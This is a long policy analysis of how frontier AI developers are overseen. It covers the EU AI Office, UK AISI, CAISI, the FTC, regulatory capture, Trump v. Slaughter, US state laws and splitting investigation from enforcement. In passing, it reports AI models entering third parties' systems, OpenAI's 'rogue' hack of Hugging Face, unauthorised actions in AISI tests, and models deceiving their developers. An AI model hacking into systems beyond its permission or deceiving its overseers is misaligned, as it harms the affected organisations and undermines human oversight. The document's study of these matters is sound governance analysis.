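The Commission also wants Europe to build its own AI industry and has to manage relations with Washington, which opposes foreign regulation of American developers. *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) describes the enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. These aims could lead officials to go easy on American companies to avoid a trade dispute, or to treat them more strictly than Mistral, the leading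 European developer.

There is more evidence of hesitation than of favouritism. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the act's implementation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more strongly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

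On the other hand, when EU legislators accepted the Commission's proposal to postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, they let the powers over general-purpose models start on time. Virkkunen promised to continue enforcing the act despite American resistance, and the office has since questioned two of the most valuable American AI companies. If the Commission opens the planned cases, it will be harder to argue that trade concerns control the office. But a commissioner responsible for both enforcement and the growth of European technology will face the same conflict in every major case.

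### Have companies become more guarded?

Developers might tell the AI Office less than they tell AISI, because AISI cannot fine them. In one case that suggests this, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act.

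But other explanations are possible. AISI had worked with Anthropic for longer and had an established testing programme, and a cybersecurity agency was an obvious recipient for a model that was unusually good at hacking. The AI Office could not yet compel access, so its difficulties may equally be evidence that it needed that power.

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily are also ambiguous. The companies' lawyers may have held material back because they expected an investigation, or the companies may have supplied what they would have given anyone. OpenAI's missing report on the May incident is weak evidence that fines make companies secretive, because the Commission could not impose fines at the time.

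Companies will probably become more careful about what they write to the office now that it can use their answers in a case against them. The Commission can partly compensate by demanding the model and testing it instead of relying on the company's description. The July regulation forbids technical or other constraints that seriously obstruct an evaluation, but the office needs testers skilled enough to notice when a company has imposed one.

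## Which bodies are most exposed to industry influence?

A developer can weaken oversight by withholding information from a regulator that wants to act, or by influencing officials so that they want to act less often. Critics call this influence regulatory capture, but many of them use the term for almost any decision that pleases an industry.

### What counts as capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own through deliberate efforts. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, specifically enough to be proved wrong, and then show that policy moved from there toward what the industry wanted and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

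One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. He predicted that as the commission aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what one interested observer expected, not what the commission did. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest thing to a proven American case. The board restricted entry to the US airline market until Congress abolished it, but they think the evidence of the airlines' role is incomplete.

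By the same standard, a critic who calls the softening of New York's RAISE Act capture would have to show that the original bill served the public better and that developers' lobbying produced much of the change, not just that the change helped developers.

Industry influence on an oversight body is easier to judge when there is a law to compare its decisions with. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one guide to the public interest is what legislators have enacted and courts have upheld. A critic of the EU's AI Office could compare its decisions with the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether CAISI is too close to developers.

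Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. Older theories mostly described established companies using regulation to keep out competitors. More recent complaints usually concern what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies obtain weaker rules or enforcement. Both could happen in frontier AI, where a large developer might support tests that small rivals could not afford, then press for lenient treatment of its own results.

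### Money, information and jobs

In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow explains how industries gain influence over regulators. Companies can pay lawyers to challenge every unfavourable decision, and can use lobbying and campaign donations to influence the legislators who control an agency's budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US securities regulator from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively.

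Companies have influence over regulators because regulators need to know how an industry works and what the industry can do, and often only the companies know. Officials who expect to work in the industry later may also not want to make enemies there.

People often suspect that officials go easy on companies in return for jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested this "quid pro quo" explanation with the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. If it were right, fewer officials should have moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict. The paper compared it with a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which companies hire former officials for their knowledge of complicated rules. In that case, strict periods should attract more people into regulation to learn the rules and also send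 more of them out to sell what they know.

The researchers measured strictness by counting severe formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders and suspensions of deposit insurance, for each agency, state and year. When enforcement was intense, more people joined regulators and slightly more left for the private sector. This fits regulatory schooling and is the opposite of what quid pro quo predicts. Agarwal and colleagues had similarly found that state regulators lost more staff to the private sector when they gave banks harsher ratings.

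Lucca and colleagues warned that their test was not conclusive. An agency can be strict overall while one examiner goes easy on the bank he hopes will hire him, and agency-wide totals would not reveal this. Schooling also has a drawback, because it gives officials a reason to favour complicated rules that companies need their help to understand.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, a later study of financial firms between 2001 and 2015, found that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry on the day it announced it was hiring a former regulator. Investors evidently valued these hires, but the price rise alone cannot show whether they expected the firm to gain expertise or favours.

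The clearer problem in Lucca and colleagues' data is that regulators struggled to keep staff. The median stay was six years, and staff with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than their colleagues. About 88 per cent of people who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. Even if departing staff never did companies any favours, an agency that keeps losing its best-qualified people has to keep relearning how the industry works, largely from the companies it regulates.

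### Deference at the New York Fed

Regulators can also defer to companies without expecting anything in return. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim reported that several people there thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", which made the supervisors less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused.

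The problem may have continued after the crisis. *Senate Hearing 113-570* records concern in 2014 that, by former employees' accounts, the New York Fed's examination teams had returned to "business as usual". One former examiner, Carmen Segarra, had secretly recorded meetings while helping to supervise Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

Carpenter and Moss would not accept these accounts as proof of capture, because they describe how supervisors behaved but not what banks did to cause that behavior. But the public loses much the same protection whether or not the banks caused it. People who work with a company's experts every day can come to share their assumptions about which risks are serious, and someone who joins an AI institute after several years at a developer may already share them.

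### Is a regulator of many industries harder to capture?

A long-standing argument holds that a regulator devoted to one industry is more easily influenced by it than an agency that oversees many. If so, the FTC should be less exposed to industry influence than a new agency devoted to AI. The argument combines several premises, and some hold up better than others for frontier AI.

Staff at a generalist agency are less exposed to industry influence partly because they do not deal with the same companies all the time. An FTC lawyer may investigate a chatbot this year and a chain of gyms the next, which leaves less time to absorb one industry's way of thinking. Such a lawyer can also find work in many industries afterwards, and so has less reason to please any one of them. This advantage would be much smaller for the AI engineers the agency needs, because frontier developers are among their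 most likely future employers.

Another premise is that industries have conflicting interests, so if a regulator favours one, another will complain. Companies such as Hugging Face have good reason to want strict rules on containing AI agents. But outsiders usually cannot see inside a developer, so they may not know when to complain. Industries can also unite against a regulator that annoys all of them. In the late 1970s the FTC was pursuing rules on children's television advertising, funeral homes and used cars. The affected businesses complained to Congress, which let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and then restricted its powers.

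The argument also assumes that no single industry can threaten a generalist's budget. Barkow cites a 1983 study by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran that found the FTC "remarkably sensitive" to changes in the membership of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw it. A frontier developer with a few allies on the right committee would not need support throughout Congress.

The weakest part of the argument that generalist agencies are less exposed to industry influence is the assumption that they can oversee frontier AI without relying on the industry's knowledge. In an ordinary advertising case, the FTC can buy the product and pay an independent laboratory to test it. But a handful of developers hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, and only they have the unreleased ones. An agency with few engineers may have to ask a developer to explain the developer's test logs, or hire a consultant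 who has worked for one of that developer's competitors. The agency could therefore depend on developers more than a specialist body that tests models every week would.

The generalist argument is therefore fairly strong for deciding whether to sue over a false statement, which a lawyer can check against the company's internal emails, but much weaker for deciding whether a test environment was secure enough.

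Moss and Carpenter observe that single-industry regulators have become far less common as health, safety and environmental regulation has grown. An office overseeing five or ten frontier developers would be a regulator of this older kind, so the old worries about industry influence over railway and airline regulators would apply to it more than to most modern agencies. Placing the office in a larger department would only partly help. New York's Department of Financial Services deals with a wide range of banks and insurers, but the staff who read AI incident reports will still hear from the same few companies.

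### How exposed is each body?

AI institutes are the most exposed to industry influence through jobs and information. According to Transformer, CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but the White House removed him after four days. Few people without such a background could do these jobs well. A former employee may trust old colleagues too much, but may also know which questions they would prefer not to answer.

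The institutes' dependence on permission to test is more worrying, because changing the staff would not remove it. Outsiders would struggle to notice if an institute held back a finding to keep a developer's goodwill, because it would look the same as an institute that had found nothing. CAISI has been silent about American models since June, but the administration stopped its reports, so the silence is not evidence of capture by developers.

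The FTC is less exposed to influence through jobs, for the reasons above, and developers do not fund it, but it relies on companies for information. In the privacy cases it relied for years on assessors that the companies had hired, and in the current investigation it depends on documents that the companies wrote. Those documents can be revealing if employees wrote them before they expected an investigation. But a company decides what to record, and lawyers without technical help may not notice that an important test is missing.

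Sectoral agencies vary more in their exposure to industry influence. The FAA came to depend heavily on Boeing, delegating most of its 737 MAX certification plans to the company. New York's AI office will collect its compulsory levy from very few developers. Each would supply 10 per cent of the levy if ten shared it equally, or 20 per cent if five did. By comparison, Washington Mutual, a major source of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, supplied at most 15 per cent of it.

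Barkow regards compulsory fees as a good protection from political pressure, provided companies cannot choose their regulator. Developers in New York cannot, but banks could, and Barkow notes that the two federal agencies competing for bank charters tried to attract business by overriding state consumer protection laws.

### Paying for your own rating

A body that depends on voluntary payments from developers would be the most exposed to financial influence. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies funding their own evaluators to companies paying for their credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond.

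Investors originally paid agencies such as Moody's for credit ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies selling the bonds, instead. An issuer could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so a stricter agency risked losing the fee. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of those it rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

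The fees were only one cause. The rating agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But the same payment system had caused much less trouble with ordinary corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issued those, so an agency lost little business by offending one of them. A small number of investment banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, and they could take a great deal of business elsewhere.

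An evaluator that relied on frontier developers' fees would be even more exposed, because it would have perhaps ten possible clients. Industry-funded bodies modelled on FINRA try to limit industry influence through the make-up of their boards and supervision by a government agency.

### Safeguards

It is easier to protect a new body from capture than to repair an old one. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) replied to Barkow that the public might wait a very long time for Congress to restructure an agency that industry had already captured. Bagley also testified to the Senate that interest groups influence agencies in such different ways that no single remedy would work everywhere. The evidence for most individual safeguards is thin, partly because capture is hard to measure.

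Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they work for companies they oversaw. US law bars certain bank examiners from taking any pay from a bank they supervised for a year after they leave. Lucca and colleagues did not measure whether the rule makes examiners stricter, but they warned that tightening such limits without other changes could make it harder to hire and keep good people. That risk is greater in AI because the field has so few employers. A ban on joining any frontier developer could drive away many applicants. A ban limited to developers whose models a person had recently tested would seem milder, but in a small institute one person could easily have tested models from every developer.

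Shares need a separate rule because a cooling-off period at the end of the job doesn't address them. A researcher who moves from a developer to an institute may own stock worth many times a government salary. The US Consumer Product Safety Act bars the commissioners who enforce it from holding substantial stock in companies that make or sell consumer products. An AI institute could ask recruits to sell their shares, or at least exclude recruits who hold shares from tests of their former employer's models.

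Better pay would help with recruitment, but there is less reason to think it would keep people for long. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector when local banks were more profitable, which suggests that an institute would have trouble keeping staff during an AI boom. For most of the period they studied, federal bank regulators could already pay more than the standard government scale, yet new staff still left sooner than their predecessors had. No government is likely to match developers' pay. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose making evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships for students who agree to work in public service, and rules on conflicts of interest.

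Nguyen and colleagues would put each developer's financial contribution and promise of access into a single multi-year agreement. It would cover models the company uses only internally, and the company could not quietly withdraw its money or access to its models. A legal right of access, like the European Commission's, is stronger because it does not expire with an agreement. But the New York Fed's supervisors also had a right to see what banks were doing, and according to Beim, many did not press hard enough about what they found.

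Neutral funding is difficult to arrange. Companies cannot withhold public money, but they can lobby the legislators who vote on it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, yet Barkow reports that it went decades without an increase. A compulsory levy like New York's avoids the legislative vote on funding. Voluntary industry money is safest when it pays for things like shared testing tools, which every evaluator can inspect and which do not determine whether a particular model passes.

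The right to publish makes it harder to bury a finding. Beim, an outsider, could refuse to remove an embarrassing quotation, which an employee might have found much harder. Barkow sees a similar benefit in commissions with members from both main parties, because a public dissent works as a "fire alarm" for Congress and the press. Chopra's objections to the Facebook settlement served this purpose at the FTC in 2019, but the president dismissed both of the agency's Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

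A law could require an AI institute to publish its results within a fixed time after a model's release. Some would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting findings from the start into public ratings, confidential reports to the developer and classified details, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

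## Which bodies keep their mandate when governments change?

When President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, both sued. Their lawsuit led to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which probably lets a president replace the leaders of most federal regulators at will. An agency can therefore keep its statute, budget and staff through a change of government and still reverse its priorities within weeks.

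### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five seats, and its commissioners serve seven-year terms. Congress let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When Trump returned to power in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair under Biden, resigned soon after. Trump then fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and cited none of the grounds in the statute.

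Bedoya later resigned, and Slaughter continued the lawsuit alone. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, supported her case. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a cause. The Court held that Congress could forbid such firings because the FTC's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court. Congress then created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

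On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases internally and suing companies. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

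Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling for some 90 years when deciding how much power to give agencies. She also warned that removal protection supports the other safeguards. Without it, a president can evade a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short a seven-year term at any time. The dismissals had already left the FTC with only two commissioners, both Republicans, as the National Law Review noted.

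MacCarthy (2026) calls the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* misguided but thinks it changes little. That is reasonable for the FTC under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, who had already called it the "Trump-Vance FTC", according to the law firm Weil. Presidents could also always choose the chair and fill vacancies. The ruling will matter more when a new president takes office, because they won't have to wait for vacancies to replace commissioners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects businesses to find the FTC easier to predict in the short term, because it will follow the president, but harder to predict over many years.

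### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, however, the Court ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook could stay in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenges her removal. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. He was the first president to try to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

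According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the immediate reason was that the president had not given Cook proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. He could try again after doing so, and the Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify removal. But it held that the governors' removal protection is constitutional.

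Roberts based this on the history of national banks. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, because the founders feared that political control would destroy confidence in the currency. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) treats the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks and says that "the appearance of independence" is also essential to its design.

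Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Even if the historical argument is sound, it is little help to AI oversight, because an AI regulator has no precedent from the First Congress. Congress could try giving the job to the Federal Reserve, which already supervises banks from the inside. But the Court tied the exception to monetary policy, and the Fed's claim to it might weaken if it took on a large, unrelated duty.

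### Could Congress still create an independent AI commission?

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced AI, and industry leaders endorsed the idea before Congress. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the decision rules out this option. Congress could still create an AI commission with fixed terms and members from both parties. But if the commission wrote binding rules or sued developers, the president could probably dismiss members for pursuing a company the White House favoured or for refusing to pursue one it disliked.

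Congress has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before a commission can act. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that at least one minority-party member would have to agree to any decision.

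If a president fired the minority members under such rules, the commission could not act until the Senate approved replacements. This would give developers some protection from politically motivated cases, but a president who wanted no oversight could leave the public unprotected by firing a few members.

Congress may have more freedom to protect an agency's head from dismissal if the agency only tests models and reports its findings. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished suing people from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But it did not say how to tell which offices have executive power, and Sotomayor expects the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, to lose its independence. The argument for protecting the head of a testing agency would also be weaker if Congress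 let the agency order developers to hand over models.

Wilf-Townsend would give some of the work to independent auditors, supervised by a federal agency, because a president could not fire them by letter. The agency could still put pressure on the auditors, but only through licences and contracts, which a law could make hard to cancel without a formal process.

### CAISI without a statute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how a technical body can fare when it depends on ministers' decisions. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name and promised that security standards would no longer limit innovators. His department kept it inside NIST and preserved its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but told it to concentrate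 on "demonstrable risks". Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress for any of these changes.

The White House intervened more directly in 2026. In April it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

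Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who joined in 2024, was still its head of AI safety. A future administration could therefore let CAISI publish again and find an experienced team in place. But in the meantime, customers and legislators would have gone without findings they might have acted on.

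The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the money would let CAISI do similar work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Such a law would have made it harder for Lutnick to change the centre's mission in 2025, but it would not necessarily have saved Burns's job or the reports. Congress would have to make publication a legal duty to protect the reports.

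### The FTC's orders and the Rytr reversal

The FTC's statute dates from 1914, and some of its cases have outlasted several governments. It put Facebook under an order when Barack Obama was president, fined the company for breaking it during Trump's first term, and proposed stricter terms under Joe Biden. It sued Amazon in 2023, when Lina Khan was chair, and obtained a $2.5 billion judgment in September 2025, under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. A consent order binds the company until it expires or the commission changes it, even if a new chair loses interest, although it will do little good if nobody enforces it.

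The Rytr case shows how quickly a commission can cancel an order. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that one of Rytr's AI writing tools could produce unlimited realistic customer reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to create fake reviews. In December 2024 the commission finalized an order banning Rytr from offering any such service, over the dissents of Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner.

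In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, which had lasted about a year; FTC orders often run for twenty. Inside Privacy describes the cancellation as the agency's first action under the plan. The FTC's *Rytr Order* cites the public interest as the reason for the cancellation and finds that the facts in the complaint did not support the case.

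Ferguson had made much the same argument in his 2024 dissent, so he was not simply following the White House. A Republican majority could also have cancelled the order under the old rules on dismissal. But Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that by December 2025 only Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador, were left to vote. That left no Democrat to publish a dissent from the reversal, as commissioners had done with the 2024 order.

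A twenty-year order on a frontier developer would span five presidential elections. A company that disliked its containment duties might reasonably do the minimum and wait for a friendlier commission. Advice to industry is even easier to undo because it binds no company. Branch notes that the FTC has deleted posts that warned companies against exaggerated AI claims and explained how consumer law applies to AI.

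### Is the 2026 investigation ordinary enforcement?

One plausible reading of the FTC's investigation into AI developers is that the agency is doing its normal job. Several companies' models had entered third parties' systems, and Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on subjects within its usual authority, and has said more organisations will receive demands.

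On the other reading, the administration is using the agency against a company it dislikes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused certain contract terms from the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign entities, and announced that the military's suppliers could not do business with it. A federal court blocked both measures. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Wilf-Townsend is troubled that the government seemed to focus on one company when its competitors might have been in a similar position.

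Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this, although people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. Anthropic had reported four intrusions, and its Mythos 5 model accounted for most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, so an impartial investigator would also have looked at the company early. The warning to investors is weak evidence because companies routinely list risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Better evidence would be whether Google and Meta, whose models also entered other companies' systems, receive equally detailed demands,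 and whether the FTC treats similar conduct alike when it brings or drops cases.

The Slaughter ruling makes it harder for the FTC to dispel the suspicion, because a commissioner who closed a case against the president's wishes could be fired the next day. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that the president's combined authority might be "greater than the sum of its parts". Officials who all answer to the president could cancel a developer's defence contract, impose export controls on it and send it an FTC subpoena. The developer might then put more effort into pleasing the White House than into fixing its test environments.

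### Britain and the European Union

Governments outside the United States also differ in how easily they can change an oversight body's role or leadership.

| Body | Who can change its legal powers or mandate | Who can remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Congress | The president, for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
| FTC | Congress | The president, at will |
| CAISI | Commerce secretary | Commerce Department, or the White House |
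| UK AISI | Ministers | Its parent department, under civil service rules |
| EU AI Office | European Parliament and national governments | European Commission |
| New York's AI office | State legislature and governor | The state's Department of Financial Services |

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, but it has faced much less disruption. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it after winning power in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. Unlike CAISI, it continued to publish reports about American models.

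That continuity comes from political support, which a later government could withdraw. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that Labour would make AISI an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers, but it is still part of a government department. Its links with the intelligence services may give it some protection, because other security bodies that rely on it could defend it if a new minister looked for savings. Transformer reports that AISI's interim director, appointed in September 2025, was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

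The European Union gives its oversight powers the strongest legal protection. The AI Act assigns them to the Commission, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must agree to any change. No single election can replace both. But the Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision and could reorganise it without amending the act. A new Commission could also open fewer cases while keeping all its powers.

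The act itself can change faster than one might expect from these procedures. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, and legislators agreed before the rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The AI Office could also lose experienced staff even if the law stays in place, because new recruits get contracts of at most six years. Many of the people who handle its first frontier cases could be gone before the last appeals finish.

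### US states as a fallback

A US president cannot dismiss a state attorney general or the head of New York's AI office. If the FTC did less on frontier AI, states could continue their work. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Wilf-Townsend, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for approved private organisations to assess AI systems. State governments change too, and New York softened its law before it took effect, but a single federal election cannot change every state's policy at once.

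The Trump administration has tried to override some of these laws. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, directing the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI answers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised. The FTC responded to the order with its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy.

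Courts will probably be sceptical. An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, and Branch points out that courts normally look for clear intent from Congress before displacing state consumer protection. Under the FTC Act, one set of remedies is "in addition to, and not in lieu of" those in state law. In a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court said that an agency's opinion on whether federal law overrides state law carries no special weight unless Congress has authorised the agency to decide that question. The privacy group EPIC (2026) adds that the FTC has not shown how obeying a state law would deceive anyone.

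Congress could override the states much more securely, but it has not agreed to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and override state laws. Transformer reports that the override was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

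The trade-off in that draft looks worse after the Slaughter ruling. A better-funded CAISI would be valuable, but the president could still choose its director and influence whether anyone enforced federal rules. If Congress removed the states' powers in exchange, no other American authority could step in when a president decided not to act against a developer.

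## Can testing, rule-making and enforcement be split between bodies?

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds out why, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to change the rules. The NTSB cannot write a regulation, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Since 1975 it has been fully independent of the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA. Congress made it independent because investigators sometimes have to conclude that the regulator was partly to blame, and officials are less likely to say so about their own department.

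### What the aviation split protects and what it costs

The NTSB has criticised the FAA. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off because four bolts were missing. In 2025 the board concluded that Boeing had trained and supervised its factory workers poorly, and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the accident. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have had to judge its own inspections.

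The board cannot punish anyone, but it can subpoena records and inspect a manufacturer's facilities. Airlines must immediately notify it of crashes and of certain other dangerous events, such as a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even when nobody is hurt. They must also preserve the relevant records. The UK's AISI has no such investigative powers, so its loss of early access in September 2026 is weak evidence against separating investigation from enforcement.

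The split also makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Courts cannot use the board's conclusions about cause in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines can lend engineers to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. The engineers' employers have an interest in the result, but nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The same would be true if an AI developer lent engineers to an investigation of its own system.

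The main drawback of a split is delay. TWA Flight 800 exploded in July 1996, killing 230 people, and that December the NTSB urged the FAA to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue the rule until July 2008. Some of the delay was reasonable, because no practical system for doing this on airliners existed in 1996, but the NTSB could only keep recommending action. The Transportation Department must answer each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal, so the public can at least see the disagreement. AI models are released so often that even a one-year delay would be serious.

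A split also requires two sets of experts, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to hire one set. The power to demand records is useful only if the company has kept them. Boeing, for example, could not produce any record of its staff removing the panel. An AI investigator would have the same problem if a developer had not logged what its agents did.

### California's SB 53

California has split AI oversight between two offices since January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. Both offices may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

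According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they hold most of the technical knowledge. Government bodies check the companies' claims. This approach should produce evidence for later laws without committing the state to rules that may soon be out of date.

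In California, the approach produced no report on the most important incident of its first year, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Like New York, California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer without causing such harm, but not if the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. Because the two states' definitions are so similar, New York's AI office may well reach the same conclusion about a similar case.

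Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as unfinished work.

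Expertise is a separate problem. The emergency services office prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer. It seems to be gaining some knowledge of AI, since someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works there. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The draft Great American AI Act

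The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have private auditors do most of the checking. CAISI would license the auditors and read their reports, the Commerce secretary would write the detailed rules, and the attorney general would sue developers that broke them.

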